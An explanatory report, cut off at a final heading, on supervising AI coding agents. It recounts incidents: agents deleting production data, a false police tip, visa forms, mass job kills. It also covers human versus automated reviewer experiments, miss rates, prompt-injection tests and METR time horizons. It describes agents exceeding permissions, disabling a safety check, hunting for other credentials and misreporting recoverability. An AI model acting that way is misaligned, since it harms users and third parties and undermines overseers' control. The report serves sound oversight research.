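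Railway's main repair was to add a 48-hour delay to deletions requested directly through its API, which had previously taken effect at once. Its dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would require a person at the moment of deletion. With the delay, someone has two days to notice, which would have been plenty of time for Crane. Another customer had already added a separate backup system instead of relying on either, according to sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum.

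The runaway explanation fits this case less well, because the agent was not stuck in a loop and its request cost almost nothing. Neither a spending cap nor a step limit would have stopped it. Speed mattered only because nobody could have intervened in those nine seconds.

### Anthropic's tests on live websites

Replit's and PocketOS's agents damaged their own users' systems. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had acted on websites belonging to outsiders, including federal, state and local US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on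 its own web tool.

Anthropic says these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the company withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. However, one of the organisations spoke publicly.

On 18 July, an automated test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page described an unsolved homicide and included a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the form as a witness, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the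 message from Anthropic's report.

The test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But as Anthropic acknowledges in its report, they "did not rule out form submissions". The agent showed poor judgement, because a careful person would have understood that a false statement to homicide detectives was off limits. The instructions also left a gap, which their author could have closed by adding one more rule or using saved copies of webpages instead of live ones.

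Nobody was watching when the model sent the tip. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the company told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police then found the tip in their records and confirmed that the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. They called the delay "unacceptable". The damage was small only because a spam filter happened to catch the message, not because of Anthropic's instructions or monitoring.

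An Associated Press report in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), mentions a second case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. Cross (2026) may describe the same case in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. By that account, agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after the test's practice environments failed to load. The White House's AI task force responded by telling AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately.

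Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company had already built to check its tests for models trying to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But the Haiku test gave the model internet access on purpose, so the classifier would probably not have flagged the false tip.

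### The near miss on a training cluster

The incident that best illustrates both common explanations for supervision did no damage. During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Claude Code's automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic says Claude then either found a safer method or checked with the user.

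Anthropic doesn't say whose jobs these were, but people usually share a cluster of that size, and stopping the wrong job can destroy a colleague's work. In a smaller case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer is meant to block this because the job "could have been owned by someone else".

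The mass deletion was also a runaway risk. A person watching the session might have seen the first jobs disappear, but the rest were already in the queue. The amount of work lost would have depended on how recently each job had saved its progress. For example, if the jobs used 500 GPUs and had last saved six hours earlier, the agent would have destroyed 3,000 GPU-hours of work.

The evidence is thin, however. Anthropic's account is two sentences long and appears in an article that promotes the automated reviewer. It does not give the original request, the reason the agent wanted to stop the processes, or whether anyone was at the keyboard. The article lists two other incidents that the reviewer prevented, but none that it missed. In one, the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the other, someone asked for read-only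 access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

### Why public cases do not give a failure rate

These cases show that agents can do serious damage on live systems, but not how often they do. If agents take N actions in a year, a share r of the harmful ones becomes public, and k cases are public, then the rate of harmful actions is k/(rN). With ten public cases in a billion actions, the rate would be one in ten million if a tenth of harmful actions became public, and one in a million if a hundredth did. Nobody has a good estimate of r, and it probably varies a lot. Lemkin and Crane were founders who posted on X about what had happened, but an employee who restores a table from last night's backup has little reason to tell anyone.

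Collections of incidents also have this problem because they depend largely on press coverage, and they repeat its mistakes. For example, the article on PocketOS in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25, 2026", but that day was a Saturday, and Crane's own account places the deletion a day earlier.

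The cases also can't show whether supervised work is safer. That would require comparing them with similar tasks done under closer supervision, including tasks where nothing went wrong. Ideally, they would also be compared with the same work done by people without an agent, since engineers delete production databases too. The amount of supervision isn't clear in every case. Lemkin was directing his agent and nobody was following the Philadelphia test, but Crane doesn't say whether Cursor had to ask before running commands.

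### What a human approver would have stopped

The agent's judgement failed in all four of the main cases, but other weaknesses determined how much harm followed:

| Case | Access that made it possible | Recovery | When someone or something caught it | Would a person's approval have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The development agent could change the live database | Rollback, which the agent said was impossible | Soon after the deletion | Very likely |
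| PocketOS | A token for web domains could delete any volume | An offsite copy the customer didn't know about | Within ten minutes | Probably, with a clear prompt |
| Philadelphia police | Live internet, with no rule against submitting forms | Nothing to restore; a spam filter caught the tip | After 72 days | Yes, if anyone had read the message |
| Training cluster | Commands could reach about two thousand pods | Not needed | Before the commands ran | Unclear |

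The Replit incident is the strongest case for requiring approval. Lemkin knew that the system was under a freeze, so he would have had good reason to refuse almost any change to the database. He had asked for this kind of control, but only in a message to the agent. If Replit's software had enforced the request, the agent would have had to wait for his answer.

It is harder to judge whether human approval would have prevented the PocketOS incident. The request named an operation, volumeDelete, and identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, but it did not include the word "production". A careful engineer might have asked why a routine task needed to delete anything. But an engineer who assumed, as the agent apparently did, that the volume belonged to staging might have approved the request, especially after approving dozens of harmless commands. Railway was in a better position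 to write a useful prompt because its systems had data on which service was using the volume.

Anyone who read the message in the Philadelphia incident would have known it was false. But the test was meant to run automatically on random pages, and having a person check every form would have defeated much of its purpose. Blocking all submissions would have taken less effort and been more reliable.

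On the training cluster, an automated reviewer took the place of a human approver. A person who knew the cluster would probably have refused a command affecting two thousand pods, if they were still reading closely that late in a long session.

Requiring approval would not have fixed the other weaknesses. PocketOS's token would still have had permission to delete production data, and Crane still would not have known about the offsite backup. In both database cases the data was recoverable, but the person responsible had reason to think it was lost. An engineer therefore needs to have restored data from a backup before relying on it to leave an agent unsupervised.

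Many of these incidents also began with an ordinary obstacle. At PocketOS a credential didn't match, inside Anthropic an upload failed, and in the visa case the practice environments didn't load. In Anthropic's incident log, one agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did. Another failed a safety check before a release and tried again with the check turned off. Anthropic calls this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. The false tip is an exception, since nothing had blocked the model.

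It may be better to involve a person when an agent hits an obstacle than when it later tries to run a dangerous command. If the PocketOS agent had stopped to report that its staging credentials didn't match, an engineer could have supplied the right ones in a minute. The engineer would have had to work out what the volume contained and what the token allowed before refusing the deletion, and Crane himself was wrong about what the token allowed.

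## Experiments comparing human approval with automated review

Nobody can know whether a person would have refused the command that deleted PocketOS's database, but experiments can measure how often people refuse dangerous commands mixed in with harmless ones. Anthropic reported a large experiment of this kind in August 2026, a week before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

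Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

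The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent) and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0 per cent). Auto mode blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

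Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. Some commands may have been hard for both to recognise.

The result is much worse if the person makes the final decision. If auto mode had referred the 937 commands it blocked to the testers, and they had answered as they did in the trial, they would have stopped only 137. People might read a request more carefully after a warning, but the trial didn't test that.

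The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on.

### How far the result applies to real work

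The testers weren't protecting their own code or customers, and they could safely assume that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. An engineer who sees a command aimed at the company's billing database has a much stronger reason to read it. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well experts protect systems they are responsible for.

The planted commands may also have made auto mode seem more effective than it is. A command inserted from outside may be unrelated to the user's request, which makes it easier for the classifier to reject. At PocketOS, by contrast, the agent deleted the volume while trying to fix a problem in its assigned task, and a harmful step of that kind can look like part of the work.

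Auto mode did better in the trial, but Anthropic sells it and chose a fairly easy comparison, testing whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. In March, Anthropic warned that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who checked every action carefully. The trial doesn't contradict that warning, since few of the testers seem to have checked carefully.

Even so, auto mode caught more than six times as many commands as the testers did. Low stakes and planted commands probably don't account for all of that difference. The trial is good evidence that an automated reviewer is better than a person who approves routine prompts all day, but weak evidence about how it compares with a person who makes a few important decisions.

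The developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. If each dangerous command has an 11 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the others, an agent that tries six of them has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Willison responded by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, a limit that works no matter how many times the agent tries.

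### Why published miss rates differ so much

In published tests, automated reviewers let through anywhere from under 1 per cent to 93 per cent of harmful actions, a share known as the miss rate. Some of these tests come from the companies themselves. Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, which spent two weeks attacking auto mode. Two outside groups used deliberately ambiguous requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code in April for *Measuring the Permission Gate*, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*.

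| Test | Reviewer | Harmful actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | Claude Code auto mode | 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, reported by Anthropic | Claude Code auto mode | Synthetic attacks inserted into real sessions | 12%, then 7% after changes |
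| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overreach | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injection, three categories | 0.7% |
| Ji and colleagues | Claude Code auto mode | Overreach after ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | Overreach after ambiguous requests | 54%, 93%, 80% |

Averaging these results would be a mistake. Pooling Anthropic's two March tests, for example, gives a miss rate of about 6 per cent, but only because the synthetic set is nearly 20 times as large as the set of real cases.

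The 52 real cases are the most relevant to everyday work, but the 17 per cent miss rate is based on only about nine misses. Even if the sample were random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. But Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. The cases also can't show whether people would have done better, since employees had already caught some of them.

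In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but found something in the session that looked like approval and didn't check whether it covered the full effect of the action. On the billing service, an engineer might approve re-running one customer's charge, and the classifier might treat that as permission to re-run 300 charges.

Apollo's retest shows that a company can reduce the miss rate for a particular kind of attack. Apollo gave Anthropic successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. The fall in the overall miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent is less convincing, because it also counts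 the attacks Apollo had shared. Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate in real use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

In OpenAI's results, Auto-review's miss rate depended heavily on which actions counted as harmful. It missed 0.7 per cent of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories, but 9.8 per cent when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering. They explain that the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

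People also disagree about which actions are dangerous. In Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two tests of the same reviewer could therefore produce different miss rates just because different people labelled the actions.

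OpenAI reports that Auto-review interrupts users about 200 times less often. That figure measures convenience rather than safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would never interrupt anyone. Auto-review's approval rate of about 99 per cent is also weak evidence of its judgement, because Trębacz and colleagues measured it on requests that users had approved, perhaps without reading them carefully.

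### When nobody has stated the rule

The highest miss rates come from 128 software-operations tasks that Ji and colleagues wrote to be ambiguous. The user's aim is clear in each task, but the request doesn't specify which items the agent may touch or how risky its actions may be. Claude took 253 actions that changed something. More than a third were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Of the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70 per cent of the harmful ones and blocked 32 per cent of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate, because the work was so different.

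Yang and colleagues studied why reviewers do so badly on the same tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 actions that broke the answer key's rules, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

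The researchers then added one rule to each request, saying what the agent could change, and resubmitted the same actions to the three reviewers. In this rerun, the reviewers missed 67 to 92 per cent of the harmful actions under the original requests. With the rule stated, they missed 8 to 26 per cent and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, Yang and colleagues found no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

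For the billing repair, this suggests that the instruction "re-run last night's failed charges, but only for customers who still owe us money" would protect customers better than a stronger reviewer. Switching to a stronger model did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It seemed to help Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. However, the researchers' rules were complete because they came from the answer key, while an engineer has to think of the right rule before the agent finds a way to break it.

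Some errors remained even when the rules were stated. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of 84 forbidden actions low for authorisation, yet it approved 16 of the 30 of those that it considered only medium risk. Other errors came from missing information. In a version of the test that used the same checking procedure for nine models, stating the rules cut the miss rate to 9 per cent. Letting the models read the results of tool calls, which Anthropic's classifier never receives, cut it to 2 per cent.

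The reviewers weren't consistent either. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Neither study tested people on these tasks, where a person might do better than an automated reviewer. Anyone with some technical knowledge could have recognised the commands in Anthropic's trial as dangerous. But only the user knows whose files they meant, or that the company promised not to charge one customer until Tuesday. A user who reads the prompt can supply this information, which no automated reviewer could have inferred.

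### Prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, with ten attempts at each. It covered the latest public versions as of 17 July 2026, Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5.

According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 5.83 per cent succeeded. Without a reviewer, the success rate averaged 0.09 per cent against Anthropic's latest models and was 19.03 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

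These figures reflect the models more than their reviewers. Claude resisted nearly every attack by itself, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review had the worse final score, but it prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so the test provides better evidence that auto-review works as a reviewer than that auto mode does.

If all 720 attempts were independent, a score of zero is still consistent with a true success rate as high as about 0.4 per cent. If the ten attempts at each scenario tended to turn out the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 independent attempts, and the rate could be as high as 4 per cent. The attacks were tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could tune them against the current one. The test left out the protections in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI released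 a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. According to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a researcher named Rehberger reported later that month that attacks against Opus 5 in auto mode had succeeded in three or four runs out of five. Five runs are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that such attacks are possible.

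### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic has also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database, scored 7 out of 10. Anthropic found that 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

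Unlike the trial, this comparison uses people's real projects, but Anthropic didn't assign anyone to a mode at random. Engineers who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. If so, the manual sessions would contain more severe harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then turn up in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode, so the percentages can't show which mode is safer overall.

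### Other studies of people supervising agents

People did much better than Anthropic's testers in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions.

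The 34 people in this group had only 18 decisions to make, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Thirty approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling. As in Anthropic's trial, no real money or data was at risk, so low stakes alone don't make people approve nearly everything.

In a second group, Yan's automated reviewer, a model, handled routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. It correctly referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46 per cent of them, and these went ahead because a person had the final say. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make participants noticeably stricter.

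A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, largely because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me" and then said yes when asked.

The wording of an approval prompt can matter as much as the number of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

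Habit also seems to affect people who review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half, and they wrote fewer comments. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a further analysis of the same data, found no measurable decline in how specific or useful the comments were.

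Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu and colleagues found that 70 per cent of surveyed developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much each developer used agents.

Two laboratory studies found that people are often confident about work they have checked badly. In one, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced errors the automatic tests didn't catch. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 tasks. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded, so time spent was a better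 guide than confidence to whether someone had checked properly.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent's answer when they missed an error. In an earlier round, participants often defended wrong answers by saying the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

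Supervision helped more in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which studied websites designed to manipulate their visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent. They often ended the task when the agent did something they didn't expect. Stopping the task is cruder than judging each command and leaves some tasks unfinished, but the person doesn't have to work out exactly what went wrong.

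## Tests of how long an agent can be left alone

How closely people need to supervise an agent depends partly on how often it makes mistakes. If an agent almost always repaired the billing service correctly, a reviewer would find few errors, and the engineer could leave on Friday without much worry. The best-known measure of what agents can do without help is the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

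*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest results, published in November. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. These horizons don't measure how long an agent can safely go unwatched.

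### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how an agent's time horizon is measured. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the average time of those who succeed as its length. It then runs the agent on each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

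The 27 hours therefore measure how hard the tasks are, and an agent typically finishes a task several times faster than a person would. METR also counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent parts. Debugging a complex system can count as long because each fix reveals a new problem. The weekend checks on the billing service do not, because they are one short task done 360 times. An agent that handles each check correctly 99 per cent of the time has less than a 3 per cent chance of getting through the weekend without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is about 70 per cent.

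Estimates are least certain for the best models, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours. The tasks it added in November extend the range, but METR still has to know how long each task would take a person, and Cotra notes that for long tasks this time is more often guessed than measured.

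*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined how much these human times affect the results. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any single horizon.

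### How agents do on real work

OpenAI has measured how often agents finish tasks its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

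The type of work made a bigger difference than its length. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for users. A company that relied on an average would trust its agents too little with monitoring and far too much with writing that code. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

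These figures could be too high or too low. Researchers probably hand over tasks they expect an agent to manage, which would raise the success rate. They may also step in to save time when the agent would have finished by itself, which would lower the rate.

If OpenAI's agents complete slightly less than half of tasks lasting two to four hours, their horizon on this work is roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ. Some of the gap probably arises because METR times people who are new to each task, whereas an OpenAI researcher's estimate of two hours may assume years of familiarity with the code. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did much worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

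Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap at 80 per cent success. Naam predicted METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability, and compared them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The prediction for the best models at the start of September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam instead used predictions for the same models the companies were using, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

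The predicted horizons are the weak part of this argument, since METR did not measure them. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks in the company data may have been impossible for anyone. But other evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index.

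### Why success half the time is too little

An engineer would not leave the billing service to an agent that fails every other time. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple way to convert a horizon into the length of task an agent can complete more reliably. Suppose that every hour of task length carries the same risk of a mistake that ruins the whole task. The chance of success then halves with each additional horizon of length, as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. If the horizon is h, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

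p = 2^(−t/h)

and the longest task it can complete with probability p is

t = h × log₂(1/p).

As an illustration, if an agent's horizon is 27 hours at 50 per cent success, the model gives 8.7 hours at 80 per cent, 4.1 hours at 90 per cent and 23 minutes at 99 per cent. Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data well, but cautioned that nobody knew whether it would fit other sets of tasks.

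METR's published estimates suggest that the half-life model is too optimistic about reliability. For GPT-5, METR reported a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. Ord's formula would have predicted an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50 per cent and 63 minutes at 80 per cent, whereas the formula gives 4 hours 40 minutes at 80 per cent.

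METR fits a different curve,

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two published horizons for a model are enough to work out its b. The table applies the half-life formula and the slopes for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 to a horizon of 27 hours:

| Chance of success | Half-life model | METR's curve, GPT-5's slope | METR's curve, Opus 4.6's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
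| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes | 16 seconds |

The last column is probably too low. METR (2026) found in March that a modelling mistake had inflated the 50 per cent horizons of recent models, and correcting it lowered them by up to 20 per cent. Even so, the bottom row shows that a 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to 99 per cent reliability, since the 99 per cent horizon ranges from seconds to almost half an hour depending on the curve.

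METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred were broken, a perfect agent would score 99 per cent. Similarly, a company testing an agent for its own use needs about 300 independent attempts without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the agent fails less than once in a hundred attempts.

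Length is only one of the things that make a task hard, which helps explain why METR's curve is flatter than Ord's. METR reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that can't do a certain kind of work will fail at short examples of it too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Giving an agent a three-minute job instead of a half-hour one may therefore do little for its reliability, whereas the half-life model predicts about a tenth as many failures.

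OpenAI's results depart from the half-life model in the same way. The model assumes a constant risk of failure, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Agents completed 46 per cent of tasks in the two-to-four-hour band, so the model predicts about 21 per cent in the next band, but they completed 35 per cent. In the March figures, the model predicts 5 per cent, but agents completed 13 per cent.

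Reliability should still improve as horizons grow, and METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trend at 50 per cent. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months and the curves keep their shape, agents would reach a 99 per cent success rate on 27-hour tasks in about 22 months under the half-life model, or in nearly four years under METR's curve with the Opus 4.6 slope.

### What checks and retries can add

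The agents METR tests can notice and fix their own mistakes during a run, so the measured time horizons already reflect some self-correction. A company can further improve the odds of success by checking the work along the way.

Suppose a 27-hour task consists of 27 one-hour stages, and the agent has an even chance of completing all of them. Under the half-life model, it gets each stage right about 97.5 per cent of the time. If a test catches every failed stage and the agent gets one more attempt at it, the chance of completing the task rises from 50 to 98 per cent. If the test catches only half of the failures, the chance is 70 per cent. A good test can therefore improve the chance of success as much as a far better model would, without requiring a person to be present.

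The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. GPT-5's results show why that can be wrong. Suppose an agent always completes a third of its tasks, never completes another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, so its overall success rate is 50 per cent. If its failures were independent, checking perfectly for failure and retrying once would raise that to 75 per cent. Here, one retry raises it to only 58 per cent, and no number of retries can raise it above 67 per cent. On the tasks the agent never completes, someone has to notice that it is stuck and give the work to a person or a different model.

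A retry also has to start from an undamaged state. An engineer can restore yesterday's configuration file and let the agent try again, but a second attempt doesn't help a customer the agent has already charged twice.

### Whether the agent plays by the rules

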